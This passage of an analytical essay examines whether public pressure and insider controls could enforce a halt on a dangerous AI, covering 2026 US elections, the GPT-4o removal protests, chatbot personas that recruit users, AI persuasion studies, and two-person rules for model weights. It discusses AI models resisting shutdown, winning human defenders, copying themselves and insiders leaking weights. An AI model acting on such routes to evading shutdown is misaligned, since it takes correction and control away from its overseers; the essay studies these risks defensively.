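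Trump's administration had also opposed binding state rules. In February it wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that a Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable". The bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that its author, Doug Fiefia, unseated a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop Republican voters from choosing him, though the margin can't show that they chose him because of AI.

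On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord may be a response to public alarm, since it offers a version of the independent oversight that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted. It may also be a way to relieve the pressure for a law. Either way, a company that breaks its promise may suffer embarrassment, but the accord gives no official the power to shut down a dangerous system.

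### What the midterms decided

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

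However, in an NBC poll the month before, only 3% of voters had named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the two figures are consistent, because voters blamed data centres for higher electricity prices and many put the cost of living first. The form of the questions also matters, because it is much easier to agree that something was a major factor when an interviewer names it than to rank it above everything else.

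Ohio's Senate race was perhaps the clearest example of one decided by the issue. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate, campaigned mainly against data centres and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were a serious liability for Husted, and Brown beat him. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after attacking him for changing his mind about data centres too late.

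A few candidates campaigned on regulating AI itself. Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI laws in Colorado's legislature, made them central to his successful run for the House (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, also won a seat, as did William Lawrence of Michigan, who had called for a pause on AI development. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost his primary in June.

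None of these results can be confidently attributed to AI. Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, including in states where AI was hardly an issue, and Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, called talk of an AI election "wish-casting". Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. It is also possible that Democrats in difficult races were the most likely to run such ads.

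### The committees and their money

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which has the same name as Politico's pollster but is a different body, wants stricter rules. One of its leaders is Brad Carson, the former congressman who argued for keeping AI a human tool at Faggella's symposium. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

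| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that just 5% of direct spending by the two biggest AI networks went to contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The most surprising loss was Senator Darline Graham's in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. The network spent more than $4 million supporting her.

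Money did not reliably win elections for the other side either. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him.

The AI industry was divided in the contest. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First's main fund raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but he backed out after the Bores race when many of his own staff at OpenAI objected. Employees can make that kind of complaint without access to a model's weights, but only if they care what happens.

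### Congress since the election

Members of Congress have so far proposed many more measures than they have voted on. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reporting, to let states keep stronger laws of their own. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu wants to pass the bill before the old Congress ends, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

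Representative Ro Khanna is planning a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. If Congress passed it, voters would have made it riskier for a sympathetic engineer to help an AI, even if her views stayed the same.

The related bill that has advanced furthest is about electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change how the federal government issues permits and protect households from the energy costs of data centres. Congress may also restrict exports of AI chips in its annual defence bill, but this is poor evidence that fear of AI influenced anyone, because the push for restrictions gained strength from a scandal over the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent.

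A binding law on frontier models needs 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supports it. It also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. With everyone voting and all Democrats in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light regulation, which he favours.

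### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of data centres won far more, and faster. According to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on 3 November and favoured new limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a tally for the whole year in which voters favoured more limits in 46 of 47 measures.

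The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that ballot measures in at least six places banned data centre construction and stopped all planned facilities. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, and only another public vote can lift it. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, outright bans won 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Citizens, rather than officials, had started more than half of the measures. Opponents won even though technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group's estimate cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

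Texas changed its policy without a referendum. Governor Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced that it would issue no new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that some permits were still going out, and the state had to shut down its automatic system. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only" and has promised a full moratorium. A governor can evidently change course within months when voters are angry enough, but someone outside the government has to check whether the change is real.

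Many of the local victories are narrower than they appear in headlines. Some measures apply only to projects that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. State law often protects projects already approved. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable because new ones will be harder to build. A misaligned model would presumably run in an existing data centre, and a town that had refused to host a new one would have no say over it.

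### Why the same public moved one and not the other

People had more immediate reasons to oppose data centres than the risk of human extinction, though extinction would be a much bigger harm. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community. Water use and noise also angered people.

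Some observers think the two fears are related. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says data centres stand for people's fear of being replaced by AI and losing their jobs, along with the price of energy. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* instead treats them as "two distinct channels of opposition" to the same thing. Voters' stated reasons better support the second view. If that view is right, the votes against data centres are weak evidence of how many people would defend a halt on a dangerous model.

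The rules of each contest probably matter even more than the motives. A developer who wants to build a data centre needs permission, so the town can stop the project by refusing. A company that wants to train a new model mostly doesn't need permission, so opponents of superintelligence must persuade the House, 60 senators and the president to require it. They also can't bypass reluctant politicians with a referendum, as the citizens of Urbana did, because the United States has no national referendums.

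Refusing a data centre is also easy for a town, because the project can go elsewhere. People in Urbana did not have to decide whether to let China win the AI race. For the same reason, a local ban may do little to slow AI down. Elon Musk responded to the results by saying that data centres in space looked "pretty appealing right now."

### What political scientists would expect

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) helps explain the difference. Culpepper studied fights over corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan and found that business usually gets its way on issues that most voters ignore. On those issues, politicians rely on companies' expertise and settle the rules in committees and working groups that few people watch. Once voters start paying attention, politicians have something to lose by siding with business, and lobbying works less well.

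By this account, AI became a noisier issue in 2026. The industry's committee retreated to safe seats, and some politicians it had helped distanced themselves from its aims. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, but he came out for state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Even so, companies and the president negotiated the White House accord through quiet politics, among themselves, in the noisiest month the issue had ever had. Much of what Congress has left to settle is also quiet. Companies will follow the details, but few voters will follow an argument over whether federal law should set a minimum or a maximum for state audit rules.

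Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They then estimated how far the outcome depended on the preferences of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. With all three in the model and each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficients were 0.03 for middle-income people, 0.76 for high-income people and 0.56 for interest groups. Middle-income people seemed to have almost no influence independent of the other two groups.

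Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the test behind this result would greatly underestimate average citizens' influence even if they had a lot, and that the model explains little of the variation in outcomes. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that the middle and the rich agreed in about nine out of ten cases in the same data. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns (2015) argued that average citizens can get much of what they want simply because the affluent want it too. Gilens and Page accept that the two groups often agree, but argue that getting your way because powerful people share your wishes is not the same as having power.

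For AI, the dispute over who wins may matter less than the advantage of the status quo, which appears in the same data. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time. At that rate, the AI safety standards that 86% of the public wants would have slightly worse than even odds of being adopted by 2030. Nobody knows how well the figure applies to a technology this unusual, with rich and powerful people on both sides of the argument.

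### Two ways to read the missing law

The public opposes replacement but still has no binding federal law, which looks like evidence against the counterargument. Sixty-four percent of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the main result is an unenforceable accord. It is therefore hard to believe that a change of one percentage point would decide whether a halt succeeds. In the earlier formula, the public's *M* would be close to zero.

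One defence of the public's power is that laws take time. Coxon resigned only about three months before the start of December, and the members of Congress elected in November don't take their seats until January. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a federal law this quickly is 5% if the public has real power and 1% if it doesn't. The chance of no law is then 95% with that power and 99% without it, so the absence of a law barely helps distinguish the two cases. Even four years without a law would be weak evidence that the public lacks power, because popular changes often fail.

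But the counterargument can still fail in practice if the public takes too long to win. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a halt that depends on replacing him would come more than two years after the alarm. That might be soon enough only if AI advances slowly.

The lack of a federal law also doesn't show that public opinion has no effect, because a law may need both public support and a willing president. While the president is unwilling, extra support changes little, and *M* is low. If a president who favoured a law took office, the same few points of public support could decide the votes of wavering senators, and *M* could become large even if people's feelings about AI stayed the same. States already have some binding laws, and voters have just elected two of the people behind them to Congress.

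Public opposition may also be preventing things, which a count of new laws would miss. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. If enough voters accepted AI replacing humans that politicians lost this fear, the industry's committees could return to the contested races they had abandoned, and a governor like Donalds would have less reason to defy those committees.

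## The users who fought the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and used it as the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot. When the company removed the model in August 2025, users protested, and it restored access for paying users in about a day. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite further protests. The users who won that brief reprieve were a much smaller group than the Americans who wanted to restrain AI in 2026, who got no binding federal law. The GPT-4o protests are the clearest case of ordinary people resisting the removal of an AI. They matter to the political half of the counterargument because a government that halted a popular model might face the same reaction.

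### Removed, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that users had no notice. Accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote an angry Reddit post, which got 10,000 upvotes, calling the change a "bait-and-switch" and crediting GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

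The next day Sam Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and promised to restore the model for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he soon extended access to every paying customer and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he also admitted it had been "a mistake" to suddenly withdraw models people relied on for their work.

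Users could still select GPT-4o for another six months, but they did not always get it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that in late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. This was already a partial withdrawal for people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant.

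On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to other models and had liked GPT-4o's warmth. Newer models now offered more warmth and creative help, it said, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking its promise about notice. OpenAI still retired the model on the planned date, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

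Even then, business, enterprise and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On 17 February, outside programmers lost access to the version that had run in ChatGPT, but Wu found in August that OpenAI still offered them an older version from November 2024. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from most of its users, but a halt on a dangerous model would have to end all of these forms of access.

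### How few people it took

OpenAI's 0.1% would be about 190,000 people choosing GPT-4o if ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, the figure used in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay about chatbot characters. It would be 700,000 people based on the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025. The lower estimate is probably closer because OpenAI was describing daily use. But both user counts date from 2025, so if ChatGPT kept growing, the true number in January was somewhat higher.

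The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could still use it. Free users could not choose GPT-4o after August 2025, but OpenAI presumably counted them in the total. If one user in 20 was paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

Far fewer people campaigned. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected the 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. These posts are a small part of the protest, much of which took place on Reddit and in other languages. Wu later gathered 61,846 original posts from an eight-month period. But the campaigners were still a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

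The users could win because they had to persuade only one company, and OpenAI could easily bring back a model it had been running the day before. If 190,000 people each paid $20 a month, OpenAI was receiving $3.8 million a month from them, and some were threatening to leave. Nobody had much reason to campaign against them, because people who preferred GPT-5 could keep using it. A halt on a dangerous model would be different, because keeping the model running would put everyone else at risk and a company could not lawfully ignore a government order to please its customers.

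The second campaign, in February, failed in different circumstances. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, most users had moved to newer models, and those models let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounded. Lai argues that the forced removal in August turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights, citing the finding that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. That is only a correlation, and users may have written about both when they were angriest. Still, Lai's argument fits what happened in February, when OpenAI gave users time to adjust and did not have to back down.

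An emergency halt would look more like the August removal. A government that feared a model was about to escape could not give users six months to get used to losing it, and the delay would also give the model more time to win their support.

OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to escape, but it knew of safety problems. It had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and days before the August removal it said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It restored the model anyway. In November an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon," according to Wu. In this dispute, unlike the insider argument, an insider wanted the model gone and members of the public wanted to keep it. But one employee's post is weak evidence of what insiders in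 general think, and another insider, Altman, decided to bring the model back.

### Attachment to one model

Lai and a second coder also sorted the August posts by what people said they had lost. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work; each figure includes the 6% that did both. More than half fitted none of the ten categories. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely successive GPT models handle vulnerable users, treats the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities. That may be right about many of the protesters, but some posts were about work, and a designer who has built a routine around one model has a practical reason to object when it is withdrawn.

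Neither reason for wanting GPT-4o back is successionist. Someone can miss a favourite chatbot and still be horrified by the idea of AIs running the world. The protest also went against the successionist argument that a better mind ought to take over, because OpenAI had offered these users a more capable mind and they didn't want it. One of them wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

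A person attached to GPT-4o would have to take three more steps to become a successionist. First, she would have to believe that the model's own existence matters, so that retiring it wrongs the model as well as her. This may not be hard, since many Americans already think that AIs may one day have feelings. Second, she would have to extend her concern to AIs she had never talked to, including the GPT-5 that replaced her favourite. Third, and by far the largest step, she would have to accept that AIs should become dominant, even at humanity's expense. Many people believe that animals can suffer and deserve protection, but hardly any of them want animals to be dominant.

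Users who are attached to a model can obstruct its shutdown without holding any successionist beliefs. If a government tried to shut down a misaligned model, a lonely user and a successionist might sign the same petition. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety problem. A survey that measured only support for succession would therefore undercount the people who might resist a shutdown.

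However, attachment protects only the models that people know. A company may discover dangerous behaviour in a model it has never released, as in the invented case of the model preparing to copy itself. Such a model has no customers, so only insiders could grow fond of it.

### Whether an AI could recruit its own defenders

No one has shown that GPT-4o tried to gain its following. Lopez's essay on "personas", the characters that a chatbot plays in conversation, describes something closer to deliberate recruitment. Lopez read the posts of hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Typically, a user comes to believe that a persona has "awakened", usually in GPT-4o, and starts posting its manifestos online. The AI soon writes most of the user's posts.

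Many of these users then take on projects for the persona. Some share "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others keep "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to recreate it, even on another company's model. Some campaign for AI rights or publish texts meant to end up in the training data of future models. A few write plans for a successor to the present civilisation. Of all these projects, the plans come closest to successionism, though Lopez found them silly and unrealistic.

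There were almost no such cases before January 2025, and the number rose sharply in April. Lopez counts the August protest as a success for GPT-4o and warns that future models will know the tactic works. But the essay does not show that people with these personas made up much of the #keep4o campaign, or that any persona asked for a campaign. It also relies on accounts Lopez picked by hand, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Activity fell noticeably in August, probably, Lopez thinks, because OpenAI had removed the model. If so, a following that depends on daily conversation may weaken quickly once the conversations stop, unless users can move the persona elsewhere.

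Lopez thinks the behaviour probably arose without the AI intending it, just as a biological parasite spreads without planning to. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, notes that this comparison had mostly been used to describe the cases, and examines what it predicts. One reader of Lopez's essay rejected the comparison, arguing that people who believe they have found a conscious being in distress will naturally try to help it. The reader called this misguided altruism and said it makes no sense to describe the behaviour while ignoring what these people believe. Lopez replied that a willing host can still have a parasite, and that the AIs had also encouraged these users to overestimate their own importance.

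The disagreement affects how hard these people would be to win over during a halt. Users who had enjoyed the flattery might lose interest when it stopped. Users who thought they were rescuing someone might take real risks, and would probably need evidence that the AI could not suffer before they gave up. Personas that claim to be conscious may also spread best because, as *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues, they trigger people's protective instincts.

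*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about how persuasive AIs are, though not about whether they can recruit. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The AIs, which included a version of GPT-4o, were instructed to persuade by giving information. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

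| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, relative to the comparison group | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the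 coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the comparison group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

But most of the change in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect among these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. So an AI that briefly changes someone's mind about a policy has not gained a loyal supporter. Giving away part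 of a £1 bonus is also very different from joining a protest, let alone defying a government.

These results may understate how much a popular chatbot could influence people. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, while some people had talked to GPT-4o for more than a year. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, though the researchers say nobody has tested this yet. GPT-4o's admirers also valued its warmth, a different source of influence from the many facts used in the experiments. And a model facing shutdown might not need lasting loyalty. If politicians were going to decide within a week, people would only have to oppose the halt during that week.

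The companies that run the chatbots could also affect such a contest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers can decide which positions their models argue for. A company could have its chatbot argue for or against a halt, depending on which it wanted. So even where the public's opinion decides the outcome, a few insiders may have unusual influence over that opinion.

### Whether a model could have rights of its own

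Protesters would have another way to delay a shutdown if courts treated an AI model as a legal person. A lawyer could ask a judge to keep the model running until its case was heard, and even a hopeless lawsuit might take time to resolve. Some American states have tried to prevent this. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects, and a 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient.

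Laws like these do not stop people from suing in their own names. A subscriber could sue the company for breach of contract, and a business that had built its product on the model could sue over its losses. Neither would have to argue that the AI had rights. The laws also depend on public opinion in the long run, because a legislature can repeal them if enough voters come to think AIs deserve protection.

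In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. One reason was safety, since some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

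Such a commitment leaves a company free to stop running a model, because it can keep the weights in storage. The commitment might even make users more willing to accept a halt, since they could hope that the model would return. But the company would have to guard the weights against its own staff as well as outsiders for as long as it kept them.

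## Rules that require more than one person to approve an action

A company can use multi-party control to guard a model's weights against its own staff. According to the control half of the counterargument, this makes a sympathiser inside the company much less dangerous than her access suggests. How much less dangerous she is depends on whether companies apply such rules and on how likely the other approvers are to share her views.

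### Two people for a nuclear weapon

The best-known example is the two-person rule for American nuclear weapons. Missile crews have to turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both quickly, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The rule also covers routine work such as maintenance and transport. The U.S. Air Force set out the rule in detail in *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which it has since replaced with *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020).

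Under the 2013 instruction, each unit marked "no-lone zones" where nobody could work alone. Both members of a team had to pass a reliability screening, know the safety requirements and be able to recognise an unauthorised act promptly. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team, and the person controlling the entrance could not count as the partner of someone inside. A breach occurred as soon as anyone had a chance to tamper alone, even if they touched nothing. Service members who ignored these rules broke military law.

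The Air Force made it much easier to stop an act than to perform one. Its instruction required two people for work on a weapon, but each had to take "immediate, positive steps" to stop an unauthorised act and could do so without the other's consent. The instruction allowed exceptions in emergencies that threatened people or the weapon's security.

AI companies can't copy this arrangement exactly. Mistakes are harder to define at an AI company because researchers change their experiments all the time, while nuclear crews follow written procedures that make a wrong step easy to spot. A company also has more reason than the Air Force to prevent the first mistake, since anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can make more, while someone who steals a warhead has only one.

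### What AI companies say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest public description of such rules, as part of the safeguards introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. To access the model's weights, an employee must identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and requires extra reviews of some changes to sensitive code. The code reviews matter because a sympathiser could do harm without copying a model, for instance by weakening the software that monitors it.

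However, Anthropic placed "sophisticated" insiders outside the scope of these protections. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the people the insider argument is about. The approval rule still applies to them, but in 2025 Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards would be enough to stop them. It said it would strengthen the protections as it prepared for higher security levels. In a post about the 2026 version of its safety policy, it wrote that it had been working to improve them since then.

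OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to the weights of unreleased models, along with encryption, logging and continuous monitoring. The company also screens its staff and watches for unusual activity. It doesn't say how many people must approve a request or how it chooses them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level that "may include" measures to prevent unilateral access, but only once a model has substantially accelerated AI development. For the misuse of models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the company judges that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk from insiders. The framework also allows weaker security than it recommends if, for example, that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google's practice may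 well be stricter, since the company says its security often exceeds these minimums.

Google DeepMind's security levels come from a 2024 report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research institute. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and five levels of protection. Among other steps, RAND urged companies to immediately reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing the second level and moving to the third, which is associated with insider threats. The speaker stressed that no company had said so publicly.

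### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic says that outside auditors reviewed an early design of its controls and suggested important improvements. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and have gone through SOC 2 audits, in which outside accountants test a company's controls. These are real checks, but ordinary software companies go through them too. Neither company says in its document how many people can request access to the weights or how often an approver refuses. If nobody ever refuses, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule is deterring improper requests or has become a formality.

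In the autumn of 2026, both companies began giving outside evaluators much more internal access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm and existing business partner, as its first embedded evaluator, and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

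OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will study whether its models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would catch them if they didn't. None of the four projects, as ITPro describes them, tests whether one employee could reach the model weights alone, so the assessors may learn very little about the people who guard the models. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements also fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

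Practice may not always have matched policy. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). For example, anybody who could access the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders as well as outside attackers, and in August a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. The complaints concern technical information, so OpenAI could still have had strict rules for the weights themselves.

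In October the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access. The charge is unproven, and nothing in it suggests sympathy for AI. According to The Indian Express, the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. But if the charge is true, an employee acted alone against his company in a way that no rule requiring joint approval for actions involving model weights would have covered.

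A rule requiring more than one person's approval is even harder to apply to know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads. If they were stolen or leaked, that would not keep a halted model running, but it could help someone else build another, which would make the halt less effective.

### How much another approval helps

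As an illustration, suppose that 100 people have access to a model's weights and that each has a 5% chance of being a sympathiser, whatever the others think. The 5% is the low end of the unsourced range that a commenter gave beneath Alexander's essay. If *n* people have access and each sympathises with probability *s*, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If 100 people have access to the weights and each has a 5% chance of sympathising with AI replacing humans, the chance that at least one of them sympathises is 99.4%. The company should therefore assume that somebody with access would like to release the weights, and could do so if no one else had to approve it. If each request needs approval from another person picked at random, the chance that this approver also sympathises is 5%, so a sympathiser's request will nearly always be refused. If it needs two approvers,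 the chance that both sympathise is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

The result is much worse if sympathisers can find each other, because then it only matters whether two of them exist. To get that chance, one also subtracts the probability of exactly one sympathiser:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* − *n* *s* (1 − *s*)^(*n* − 1).

At 5% this gives 96.3%, and at 1% it gives 26.4%.

| Share of insiders who sympathise | At least one among 100 | At least two among 100 | A randomly chosen approver sympathises |
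|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 26.4% | 1% |
| 2% | 86.7% | 59.7% | 2% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 96.3% | 5% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10% |

An approval rule therefore protects a company well if the company chooses the approver, but poorly if the person making the request does. When the requester chooses and 5% sympathise, the rule reduces the danger by only three percentage points.

Shortening the list of people with access, as RAND advised, helps a great deal in either case. With the same 5% chance that each person sympathises, cutting the list from 100 people to 20 lowers the chance that at least two do from 96.3% to 26.4%. Persuading four out of five sympathisers to change their minds would lower it as much, but a company can shorten the list without knowing what anybody believes.

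These figures also assume that every sympathiser would act, which is the weakest part of the insider argument. If only one sympathiser in ten would help an AI, 0.5% of insiders are dangerous. The chance that a group of 100 insiders includes at least one dangerous person is 39.4%, and the chance that it includes at least two is 9.0%. In this case, people's reluctance to break the rules provides most of the protection, and the approval requirement adds to it.

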